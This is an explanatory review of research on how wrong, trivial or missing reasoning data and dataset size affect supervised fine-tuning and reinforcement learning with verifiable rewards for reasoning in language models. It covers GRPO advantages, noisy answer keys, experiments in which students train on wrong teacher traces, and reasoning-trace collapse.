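# Data quality and data quantity in fine-tuning language models to reason

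## What noise, low informativeness and quantity mean in fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of material chosen for a purpose. Fine-tuning for reasoning uses problems in mathematics, science or programming to teach the model to work through a problem in writing and reach the right answer more often. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers, which usually contain a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to the final answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them.

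Both methods depend on material produced by people or other models, and some of it is bad. Answer keys contain mistakes, traces contain invalid steps, and collections repeat one easy exercise in thousands of versions. Better material costs money. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, report a usual price of 200 to 2,000 US dollars for a single reinforcement learning task. Developers therefore often choose between a small checked set and a large unchecked one. Researchers disagree about how much harm bad examples do and whether more examples can offset it, partly because "quality" and "quantity" each have several meanings.

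### Supervised fine-tuning

An SFT example consists of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ of $T$ tokens. At each position in the answer, the training program reads off the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next in the target. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

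Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. After each batch of examples, the program changes $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss, which makes the target answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, explains that pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference is that SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model trains on answering questions rather than writing them.

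A target token adds about 0.01 to the loss if the model already gives it a probability of 0.99, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. An answer that the model would have written anyway therefore changes the parameters very little, even if it is correct. A wrong answer with a low probability changes them a lot, because the loss depends only on the probability of the target tokens and not on whether the answer is correct. Informativeness is how much an example changes what the model can do, and a high loss does not guarantee it. A line of random characters has a very high loss, but training on it improves nothing.

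### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR needs tasks but no example traces. Each task has a prompt and a grader, the program or model that scores the attempts (many papers call it a verifier). Lambert's example is the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model writes out its working and puts the final number in a marked box. The grader compares that number with the key, 77, and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the grader usually runs the code against tests. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the share of rollouts that succeed is the model's pass rate on the task.

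The training algorithm in most of the experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. One step goes as follows. The program samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the grader gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The program then computes an advantage for each answer by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

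$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that two of eight answers to the prime-number question are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap removes the benefit of changing a token's probability by more than a set amount in one update, typically 20%, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a saved reference copy. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes another form of the update, notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. If the program divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, the two advantages become +1.62 and −0.54.

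Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so if the model reaches the correct answer, 77, by two errors that cancel out, the update makes both errors more probable along with the answer.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the general rule for scores of 0 and 1. With $k$ right answers out of $G$, the update equals the average difference between the directions that favour right and wrong answers, multiplied by the standard deviation $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 when four answers are right, 0.33 when one is, and zero when the group is unanimous. Unanimous groups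 are common on hard problems. If the model's pass rate is 5%, a group of eight contains no right answer about two times in three. Barber and Denain point out that a developer using SFT can train on one good attempt, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ.

### Four defects under one name

The prime-number question can illustrate each of the things that writers lump together as low-quality data.

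Wrong content is an error in the text the model learns to imitate. For example, an SFT example that sums the primes below 20 might count 1 as a prime and get 78 instead of 77. A trace can also contain errors and still reach the right final answer, as when two mistakes cancel out.

Wrong scores occur in RLVR, even when the question is sound. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish two sources: the key can be wrong, or the grader can compare an answer with a correct key incorrectly, for example when a program rejects 0.5 because the key is 1/2. The effect of a wrong key depends on what the model writes. Suppose the key for the prime sum is 78. If all eight answers are 77, they all score 0 and the group has no effect. If seven answers are 77 and one is 78, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven right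 ones get −0.38 each, so the update pushes the model toward the mistake of counting 1 as a prime. Noise means errors in either content or scores, and the noise rate is the share of examples or scores that are wrong.

Trivial or redundant content is correct but barely changes the model. "What is 2 + 3?" is trivial for any model that always answers 5, and the prime sum is redundant when the set already holds fifty copies with other upper limits. Whether a problem is trivial depends on the model, so a set of problems has no fixed informativeness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled 16 answers to every problem from the model they were about to train, and kept only problems with between 1 and 15 right answers. This filter also removes problems that the model never solves, which are uninformative in RLVR for the reason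 given above, although a good written solution to one of them might be valuable in SFT.

Training data can be correct and new to the model and still fail to help because it differs from the test. For example, geometry proofs may not help a model that will be tested on number problems with a single numerical answer. Sometimes only the format differs. Lambert mentions that the open mathematics dataset NuminaMath puts the final answer in a box, while MetaMath, another open dataset, puts it after the words "The answer is:". Whether such a mismatch counts as a defect depends on the purpose of the training.

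These properties vary independently. A reasoning trace with an error in its final addition may still show the model a sound method it lacked, while an error-free trace may show it nothing new. An experiment that corrupts final answers therefore does not show the effect of duplicate examples, and vice versa.

### Ways of counting quantity

The size of a training set can mean the number of distinct problems, the number of traces, or the number of tokens. A set of 10,000 traces may cover only 1,000 problems, with ten traces for each. A trace may have 300 tokens or 10,000, so two sets of 1,000 traces can differ more than thirtyfold in total tokens.

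Quantity can also be measured in training steps, which get mixed up with the other measures. A step is one update of the parameters, after one batch of examples, and an epoch is one pass through the whole set. Lambert gives a batch size of 256 prompts for fine-tuning OLMo 2, a family of open models. With that batch size, three epochs take about 12 steps on 1,000 examples and about 1,170 steps on 100,000 examples. Comparing the two sets at three epochs each changes both the number of examples and the number of updates, so if the larger set gives the better model, the extra updates may be the reason. Matching the steps would mean going through the small set 300 times, which makes the model more likely to memorise it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of examples, so a claim that a small set is "enough" is hard to assess without the number of steps.

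In RLVR, the length of training depends less on the size of the set, because the model writes new answers each time it sees a problem. Rahman and colleagues use sets of 8 to 2,048 problems with 64 prompts in each batch. When the set has only eight problems, they repeat each one eight times to fill the batch, so the runs on 8 and 2,048 problems process the same number of prompts per step. *DeepSeekMath* uses a much larger pool of about 144,000 questions and samples 64 answers to each, which comes to about nine million answers in a single pass.

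### Replacement and addition

Experiments on bad data follow one of two designs. In a replacement design, the experimenter swaps good examples for bad ones and keeps the total fixed. In an addition design, the good examples all stay and the bad ones come on top. Starting from 1,000 good examples, the sets look like this:

| Training set | Good | Bad | Total | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
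| Replacement | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Addition | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 33% |
| Clean, half size | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

If the model trained on the replacement set does worse than the model trained on the clean set, the bad examples may have done harm, or the model may only have lacked the 500 good examples they displaced. Even inert filler could produce the second effect. Training a model on the half-size clean set separates the two explanations. If it does as well as the model trained on the replacement set, the bad examples neither helped nor hurt. The addition design measures harm directly, but at a fixed number of epochs the larger set also means 50% more training steps, which complicates the comparison.

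The replacement and addition designs suit different decisions. Replacement suits a developer with a fixed budget for examples or computing time, for whom every bad example takes the place of a good one. Addition suits a developer who already has a mixed collection and is deciding whether to filter it. Testing whether quantity can make up for noise requires another comparison, in which the noise rate stays fixed and the set grows. A set of 10,000 examples at a noise rate of 50% contains 5,000 good ones, five times as many as the clean set in the table. Training on it could give better or worse results than training on the clean set, depending on how much the 5,000 bad examples hurt.

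RLVR experiments usually use a replacement design, which keeps all the problems but replaces some of the true answer keys with false ones. Rahman and colleagues do this for up to 90% of their prompts, and Zhu and Kang for up to 100%.

### Tests and transfer

Six tests recur in this literature.

- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems for American school students.
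- The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 problems in each paper, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and two papers appear each year.
- The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are the easier multiple-choice contests through which students qualify for the AIME.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote at graduate level.
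- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that evaluators can choose problems newer than the model.
- MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, with up to ten options each, in 14 subjects that include law, history and health.

One problem is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500 and 3.3 on a year's AIME, so small differences on the AIME mean little unless evaluators average over many attempts. The strongest models now come close to full marks on several of these tests, but the tests remain useful here because most of the controlled experiments use small models. Rahman and colleagues, for example, use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

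Scores also depend on how the evaluators sample answers. Zhu and Kang measure accuracy without randomness in the model's output, which gives one answer per problem. Rahman and colleagues keep the randomness, sample 16 answers per problem and report the average accuracy. Both papers also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. For a problem with pass rate $p$ and independent attempts, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same 50% average accuracy as one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, but pass@16 is almost 100% for the first model and 50% for the second. Zhu and Kang therefore use pass@k to measure the range of problems a model can solve. It works poorly for multiple-choice tests, since 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time.

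A higher score on the training problems may only reflect memorisation. Generalisable reasoning means gains that carry over to problems and subjects outside the training set, and evaluators measure it by comparing the model's scores on other material before and after fine-tuning. For a model they train on mathematics, Rahman and colleagues count MATH-500 and AMC as in-domain tests, with new problems of a familiar kind, and GPQA Diamond and a set of hard science problems as out-of-domain. *DeepSeekMath* uses "out-of-domain" for every benchmark other than GSM8K (a set of school word problems) and MATH, including Chinese mathematics tests, so an out-of-domain gain in that paper may still be a gain in mathematics. Another method is to change a rule between training and testing. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues with an arithmetic card game in which jacks, queens and kings all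 count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, so a model that has memorised solutions cannot pass.

All of these measurements assume that the test problems are new to the model. Benchmarks circulate on the web and get into pretraining text, so a model may answer correctly from memory even if the fine-tuning set contains no test problems. Developers search for word sequences that appear in both the training and test data, but they can do so only where the training data is open. Zhu and Kang include the 2025 AIME and the 2024 AMC among their tests because both appeared after the last update of the model they train.

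## Wrong, missing and incomplete reasoning in supervised fine-tuning

Most reasoning data for SFT comes from distillation, in which a teacher model writes several traces for each problem and a student model trains on them. Before training, developers normally discard traces whose final answers don't match the answer key. This filter can remove half of the teacher's output, and a trace can fail because of a single mistake in a thousand tokens. Several teams have trained students on the rejected traces. Some students did almost as well as those trained on correct traces, and others did far worse.

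### Training on wrong traces alone

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, drew 3,000 problems at random from DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The teacher model, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, generated 16 reasoning traces for each problem. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 reached the right final answer and 25,778 did not. The team trained one copy of each student model on the traces with right answers and another on the traces with wrong answers, for three epochs. They tested both copies on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per problem.

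Across four students and two loss functions, the students fine-tuned on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those fine-tuned on right traces, and improved 94.7% as much from fine-tuning. The table gives the scores in per cent for the standard loss, and its mathematics column averages the five benchmarks.

| Student | Training traces | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
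|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 6.9 | 28.1 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| | right | 26.5 | 35.3 | 21.3 | 13.8 |
| | wrong | 25.9 | 34.3 | 23.0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 19.1 | 46.1 | 16.2 | 19.8 |
| | right | 42.8 | 52.9 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| | wrong | 43.2 | 56.4 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 20.1 | 38.2 | 27.2 | 5.6 |
| | right | 39.2 | 50.6 | 24.0 | 29.4 |
| | wrong | 38.0 | 48.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
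| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 17.5 | 34.9 | 24.5 | 17.7 |
| | right | 29.2 | 42.3 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| | wrong | 26.7 | 40.4 | 32.1 | 21.3 |

The gains carry over to general knowledge, science and programming, although all the training problems were mathematical. Averaged over the three tests outside mathematics, the scores from right and wrong traces differ by at most 1.6 points, and two of the four students score higher with the wrong traces. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so the smallest student's rise from 14.4% to 23.0% may only mean that it names an option more often. Llama loses the most from training on wrong traces, keeping 79% of the mathematical gain.

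The result also held with a different teacher and different tests. With Google's Gemma3-12B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B scored 38.5% in mathematics after training on correct traces and 38.4% after training on wrong ones. On the 2026 AIME, the four students' average score rose from 1.3% to 5.5% with correct traces and to 5.6% with wrong ones. However, the wrong set was 16% larger, so at three epochs and 128 examples per batch, students trained on it received about 604 updates, compared with 521 for the correct set.

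Yu and colleagues also added wrong traces to a fixed set of right ones. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 20.4% in mathematics after 15 epochs on 512 right traces, and 26.4% when they added five wrong traces for every right one. The benefit shrank as the number of right traces grew from 512 to 5,120. Part of it may come from longer training, since 15 epochs take 60 updates on the 512 right traces and 360 on the mixed set of 3,072. A run of 360 updates on the 512 right traces alone would have separated the effect of longer training from that of the wrong traces. Still, the experiment shows that a developer with very few right traces gains by keeping the wrong ones and training for the same number of epochs.

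In a further experiment, the team varied the number of distinct problems while keeping the total at 64,000 teacher attempts, from 128 attempts at each of 500 problems to 4 at each of 16,000. The team kept only traces with right answers for training. Qwen3-4B scored 43.8% in mathematics at both extremes. Qwen3-1.7B scored 28.0% with 500 problems and 26.8% with 16,000, and the scores of the other two students each changed by 0.3 points or less. Repeating a problem therefore does little harm if each trace solves it afresh, at least with this number of attempts and problems from a single mathematics collection.

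### What one slip teaches

One possible reason a wrong trace can be useful is that SFT raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and most tokens in a wrong trace are sensible continuations. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model makes exactly one mistake while counting the integers between 100 and 200 that leave the same remainder when divided by 6 and by 8. The correct answer is 25.

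| Part of the trace | Correct? | What the update makes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| The number minus its remainder is a multiple of 24 | yes | combining two divisibility conditions into one |
| So $n = 24k + r$, with $r$ from 0 to 5 | yes | turning a condition into a formula |
| $100 < 24k + r < 200$ | yes | applying the limits before counting |
| Four values of $n$ for each $r$ from 0 to 4 | yes | going through the cases in order |
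| Four values for $r = 5$ | no, there are five: 101, 125, 149, 173 and 197 | writing "4" after a run of fours |
| $4+4+4+4+4+4 = 24$ | yes, as a sum | adding up the case counts |
| Final answer: 24 | no, but it matches the line above | giving the last total as the answer |

Only one of the two wrong entries trains a false step. The other, the last "24", follows a line that ends in 24, so it trains the student to report the total it has just computed. That habit gives the right answer when the student counts the last case correctly on a similar problem.

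The false "4" adds only 0.36 to the loss if the student already gives it a probability of 0.7. When one language model makes a genuine slip, another often gives that slip a high probability, as here, where the pattern of fours makes a "4" likely. Slips also vary from trace to trace, with a miscounted case in one and a dropped minus sign in the next, so their gradients point in largely different directions. The habits in the other rows have a larger combined effect on the parameters because they recur in thousands of traces.

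RLVR treats the same trace quite differently. It scores 0, and if other attempts in the group succeed, the update makes its sound steps less probable along with the slip. (Wrong answer keys in RLVR, which reverse such scores, have a section of their own.)

A right final answer does not guarantee sound steps. Chandra and colleagues show two traces for a problem about choosing four courses from six, where the choice must include English and at least one mathematics course. In one, the teacher counts the same programmes repeatedly and reaches the correct total of 9 by luck. In the other, it divides the cases correctly but gives 6 instead of 3 for the number of ways to choose two subjects from three, and ends with 15. An answer check would keep the first trace and discard the second, even though the second uses the sounder method. The team also read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces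 from Gemma-2-27B, and found fundamental flaws in four of the right ones and only minor problems in six of the wrong ones. For the Qwen teacher the counts were two and seven. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that right-answer and wrong-answer traces differ much less in the quality of their reasoning than one would expect from the labels. The section on automatic selection describes how the OpenThoughts project tested the value of answer checking directly.

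### Copying a way of working

Yu and colleagues explain their findings with the Behavioral Hypothesis. They believe distillation mainly teaches a student to organise what it already knows into long, step-by-step work. The student copies the habit of breaking a problem down, carrying results forward and continuing to the end, but picks up few facts about particular problems.

Qwen3-4B solved 13.1% of the training problems before fine-tuning, 36.4% after training on right traces and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. If it had mainly memorised content, the wrong traces should have lowered its score on these problems. The team also trained two larger students, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, only on problems that each had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for one model and 643 for the other, so the teacher wrote many traces for each problem. Although the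 students already knew the answers, they improved about as much as they did from training on 3,000 random problems.

The most striking support came from replacing the mathematics problems with science questions. Qwen3-4B's score on the mathematics benchmarks still rose from 19.1% to 44.6% with correct traces and to 43.7% with wrong ones, both slightly higher than after training on mathematics.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B solved 62.8% of the mathematics problems in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16), although its average accuracy was 19.1%. Training on either right or wrong traces more than doubled the average accuracy but raised pass@16 only to about 69.5%. Training thus improved the model's reliability much more than it widened the range of problems it could solve. The answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a related model, roughly doubled in length, from an average of 720 tokens to 1,537 after training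 on right traces and 1,583 after training on wrong ones.

In a more extreme test, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained a network of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained a maze, a log of the steps that a standard search algorithm took through it, and the correct path. In a second version of the data, they replaced each log with one from a different maze, so the reasoning had nothing to do with the problem. The network found a valid path in 83.3% of new mazes after training with the swapped logs, 79.9% with the correct logs and 10.0% with paths alone.

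When Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. The maze result is narrower than the mathematical ones, because the final paths were always correct. A network trained on irrelevant steps followed by right answers can learn to ignore the steps, but this doesn't help if the answers are also wrong. The result also weakens one reading of the Behavioral Hypothesis, since the network did not learn a valid search method from the swapped logs.

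### Closeness to the student's own writing

Chandra and colleagues propose another reason why a model's faulty traces can be worth training on. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B separately on three kinds of text: solutions written by people, traces from Gemma-2-27B with right answers, and traces from Gemma-2-27B with wrong answers. On MATH-500, the student scored 17% after training on the human solutions, 23% after the right traces and 19% after the wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 29%, 38% and 40%, respectively.

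The human solutions were all correct, but the student predicted them less well. Its loss at the start of training on MATH was 0.86 per token on human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the teacher's traces. The team infers that a student learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself, and that this can outweigh correctness. To test this, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, which is higher than Gemma-2-9B scored with the teacher's own correct traces.

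This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The paraphrases lowered the student's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) only from 3.996 to 3.873. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase also adds a closing line with the final answer in the form their prompt requests, so some of the gain may come from making answers easier for the scoring program to find. Each score is the student's best at any point in training, and the two-point advantage of wrong traces over human solutions on MATH-500 is a difference of ten problems.

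Their own experiment with deliberate errors shows a limit to the explanation. They prompted Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed traces for the MATH problems. One trace, for a problem in which 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and concludes that 4 gallons need 9.26 lemons instead of 3. When the team mixed such traces with correct ones in increasing proportions, the student's score on MATH-500 fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% with a quarter flawed, 14% with half, 12% with three quarters and 8% with all of them flawed. The student had scored 12% before fine-tuning.

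The starting loss on these mixtures was between 0.55 and 0.59, about the same as for the right traces. By Chandra and colleagues' measure, then, the planted errors were about as close to the student's own writing as the good reasoning was, yet they still did great damage. Closeness may help explain why a teacher's traces work better than human solutions, but it cannot explain why wrong traces from the same teacher caused a drop of four points in one case and fifteen in the other.

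### Experiments in which right traces win

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, reversed the usual arrangement by using teachers smaller than their students. Each teacher, already trained with GRPO, wrote one trace for every problem in the harder part of the MATH training set. The team compared training students on all the traces, only the correct ones, and only the incorrect ones. Scores are percentages averaged over four mathematics tests and GPQA.

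| Student | Teacher | Before | All traces | Right only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-14B | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Fine-tuning on wrong traces alone produces most of the improvement, but right traces do better for all three students, by 2.9 to 7.0 points. The evaluators sampled one answer per problem, and one of the five tests, the 2023 AMC, has only 40 problems, so chance affects its scores more. The AMC accounts for 3.0 of the 3.9 points between right and wrong traces for the largest student. On MATH-500, where chance matters less, right traces lead by 8.8 points for the smallest student and 0.6 for the largest.

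Training the 7B student on all the traces from the weakest teacher, a 0.5B model that scored 32.2% on MATH-500, lowered the student's score on that benchmark from 60.2% to 52.0%. Training on only the teacher's correct traces raised the score to 69.2%. Qualities other than correctness also mattered in this study. The same student reached 71.2% with a 1.5B teacher trained with GRPO, compared with 67.2% with a 32B teacher without GRPO training, which fits the view that students copy a teacher's way of working.

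For *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each of programming, finance, health and legal questions, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the correct answers replaced by wrong ones. A language model graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 questions per field. The researchers write in the abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data is enough to "dramatically degrade" performance.

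Their own tables do not support that threshold. For programming, the grader judged 3% of answers poor or dangerous when 10% of the training data was wrong, 5% at 25%, 10% at 50%, 29% at 75% and 49% at 90%, compared with 4% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. For finance, with obviously wrong data, it judged no answers poor or dangerous at 10% or 25%, 10 of about 100 at 50%, 57 at 75% and 84 at 90%. In their results section, Ouyang and colleagues call the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant.

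GPT-4o earned "excellent" for 89 of 100 finance answers before fine-tuning, but only 16 after fine-tuning on data that was 10% wrong. The number hardly changed with more wrong data, at 14 with 25% and 17 with 50%. If the wrong answers had caused the drop, adding more of them should have made it larger. The fine-tuning itself is a likelier cause, for example if the training answers were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. The study did not include a model fine-tuned on fully correct data, which would have settled the question, and the 0% point in its graphs is the original GPT-4o. The tables therefore show serious damage at around 50% wrong data or more, but it is unclear whether 10% does any.

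In Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, wrong traces have a large effect that is hard to attribute to other causes. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on traces that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for SQuAD-v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They then tested the trained model on BBQ, a benchmark with short passages about people of different ages, religions and nationalities. A model that fills gaps in the passages with stereotypes fails many of the questions.

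| Training traces | Score on BBQ |
|---|---|
| None | 42–49% |
| Right only | 76–87% |
| All | 64–72% |
| Wrong only | 13–16% |

Adding the wrong traces to the right ones lowered scores by 12 to 17 points, whereas Yu and colleagues found that adding wrong traces to a small right set raised them. Training on wrong traces alone left the student far worse than no training at all. The exact size of these losses is uncertain because scores vary between runs. Kabra and colleagues report 84.5% on the age questions elsewhere in the paper for the same recipe that gives 75.6% here. But the fall to 13–16% from training on wrong traces alone is well beyond that variation. Using more right traces added almost nothing, as a fifth of them gave 83.0% on the age questions and the full set gave 84.5%.

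### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in the type of error, the answer length, the ability of the student model and the difficulty of the problems that the wrong traces come from. The experiments can test some of these differences against each other.

Honest and planted mistakes have clearly different effects. Chandra and colleagues held the student, the problems and the teacher constant, and the student scored 19% after training on the teacher's honest failures and 8% after training on its deliberate nonsense. The results of Ouyang and colleagues fit this. With 75% of the data wrong, the share of acceptable finance answers was 94% with subtle errors and 43% with obvious ones, and in law the shares were 90% and 59%. Chandra and colleagues also cite earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but few logical errors that spoil every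 later step. Many of the wrong traces used by Yu and colleagues were nearly correct, so they limit their conclusion to local errors.

The contrast between full traces and bare answers is a plausible explanation, but it is untested because no team trained on the same wrong answers with and without the steps that led to them. The mathematical traces of Yu and colleagues average 1,337 tokens, so a slip leaves most of the text intact. The answers in the study by Ouyang and colleagues have no separate reasoning, and the resulting models give replies that are wrong in substance, such as advice to pour water on burning oil. Length alone cannot be the explanation, because Kabra and colleagues used written traces and still saw a collapse.

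The student's initial ability explains several of these cases. Chandra and colleagues tested Countdown, a game in which a player combines three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B solved none of the puzzles without examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it solved 36% with right traces and 16% with wrong ones, the widest gap between right traces and honest wrong ones in their study. Such a student has to learn the skill from the data. The students of Yu and colleagues could already solve at least half of the problems within 16 attempts, so they mostly needed to become more consistent. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which started at 53% on MATH-500, barely improved with either right or wrong traces. GPT-4o started at 96% to 100% in the tests of Ouyang and colleagues, so fine-tuning could do little except make it worse.

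Wrong traces also tend to come from harder problems. If a teacher solves a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, that problem contributes 15 right traces and one wrong one, while a problem it rarely solves contributes mostly wrong traces. The right set in the main experiment of Yu and colleagues therefore leans toward easy problems and the wrong set toward hard ones. If models learn more from hard problems, comparing the two sets would understate the harm that wrong traces do.

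Results from Chandra and colleagues allow a rough check on whether problem difficulty affects comparisons of right and wrong traces. On MATH, they used one right and one wrong trace for each problem where the teacher had produced both, and training on the right traces gave scores four points higher. On GSM8K, only 594 problems had any wrong trace, and they compared those traces with a random sample of right ones. The wrong traces, which came from problems that were hard for the teacher, gave scores two points higher. This pattern is consistent with an effect of difficulty, but the effect is probably small, because Yu and colleagues obtained nearly the same gains from problems their students could already solve as from random ones. Yuan and colleagues used one trace per problem, so their wrong traces also came from harder problems, but the right traces still gave better results.

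None of these differences accounts for the result of Kabra and colleagues, whose wrong traces were genuine mistakes by a capable teacher. Errors in reading comprehension may be more uniform than errors in mathematics. A mathematical trace can go wrong in many ways, but there are few ways to go wrong on SQuAD-v2, such as giving an answer when the passage contains none or declaring an answerable question unanswerable. A student trained only on such errors would see the same wrong decisions repeatedly and could learn them as rules. That would fit the student's scores, which fell to around 15% both for questions with an answer in the passage and for those without, and the maze experiments, in which consistency mattered more than truth. But nobody has tested this explanation, for example by sorting the wrong traces by type of error.

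### Data without traces

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop reasoning even when the data contains no wrong statements. Reasoning models write their trace between special markers before giving the answer. Companies that adapt these models often have only questions and finished answers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that fine-tuning on such data can quickly make the model stop producing traces.

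One study fine-tuned four reasoning models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B) on chemistry questions. The target responses contained an explanation and a final answer, but no marked reasoning trace. The models were tested every 100 updates on chemistry, GSM8K word problems and programming tasks. Valid traces soon became much rarer, even on subjects outside the training data, while the share of correct answers held up better.

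When examples have missing traces, a model quickly learns to skip reasoning because the initial loss is high and the updates are consistent. Some training formats represent a missing trace by an opening marker followed immediately by a closing marker. A reasoning model might give the closing marker a probability of 0.001 at that point, so its loss there is 6.9. The target is the same in every example, so the updates all push in one direction, unlike those from scattered arithmetic slips. After enough updates, the model closes the block immediately and answers. Other formats omit the markers, and the model learns to begin with the answer.

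Twist and colleagues call a trace valid if it is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the answer. They also report accuracy on only the responses with valid traces. Suppose a model answers 256 questions after fine-tuning and writes valid traces for 60 of them. It gets 48 of those 60 right (80%) and 118 of the other 196 (60%), so its overall accuracy is 65%. If the model scored about 80% before fine-tuning and wrote a trace every time, its reasoning is as good as before, and its accuracy fell because it reasons less often. Overall accuracy alone would not distinguish this model from one whose reasoning has become worse. In several settings, Twist and colleagues found that accuracy on valid traces stayed high while the number of valid traces fell sharply.

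Their definition of collapse is based only on form. The chemistry responses contained explanations, so a fine-tuned model could still write out its working in the answer and count as collapsed. The sharp fall in valid traces therefore does not by itself prove that the model has stopped reasoning in writing.

A simple remedy is loss masking. The training program leaves the tokens of the absent trace out of the loss, as it does the prompt. The model then trains on the answers and gets no signal about whether to reason first. Twist and colleagues found that masking kept valid traces common and accuracy high, without needing a teacher model to write traces for the data.

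### Traces that stop too early

A trace is truncated when the teacher reaches its length limit before finishing. Yuan and colleagues capped their teachers at 4,096 tokens. A trace that hit this cap would have no final answer and so would count as wrong, even if every step were sound. Such limits can therefore group long but sound reasoning, probably from the hardest problems, with real errors.

The steps in a truncated trace teach the same things as the steps in a complete one, but the cut can affect how the student learns to stop. If the data format adds an end marker after the cut, training makes the student more likely to stop in the middle of an argument. If it doesn't, the student gets no practice in finishing, and a set with many such traces could produce a model that keeps generating until it reaches its length limit.

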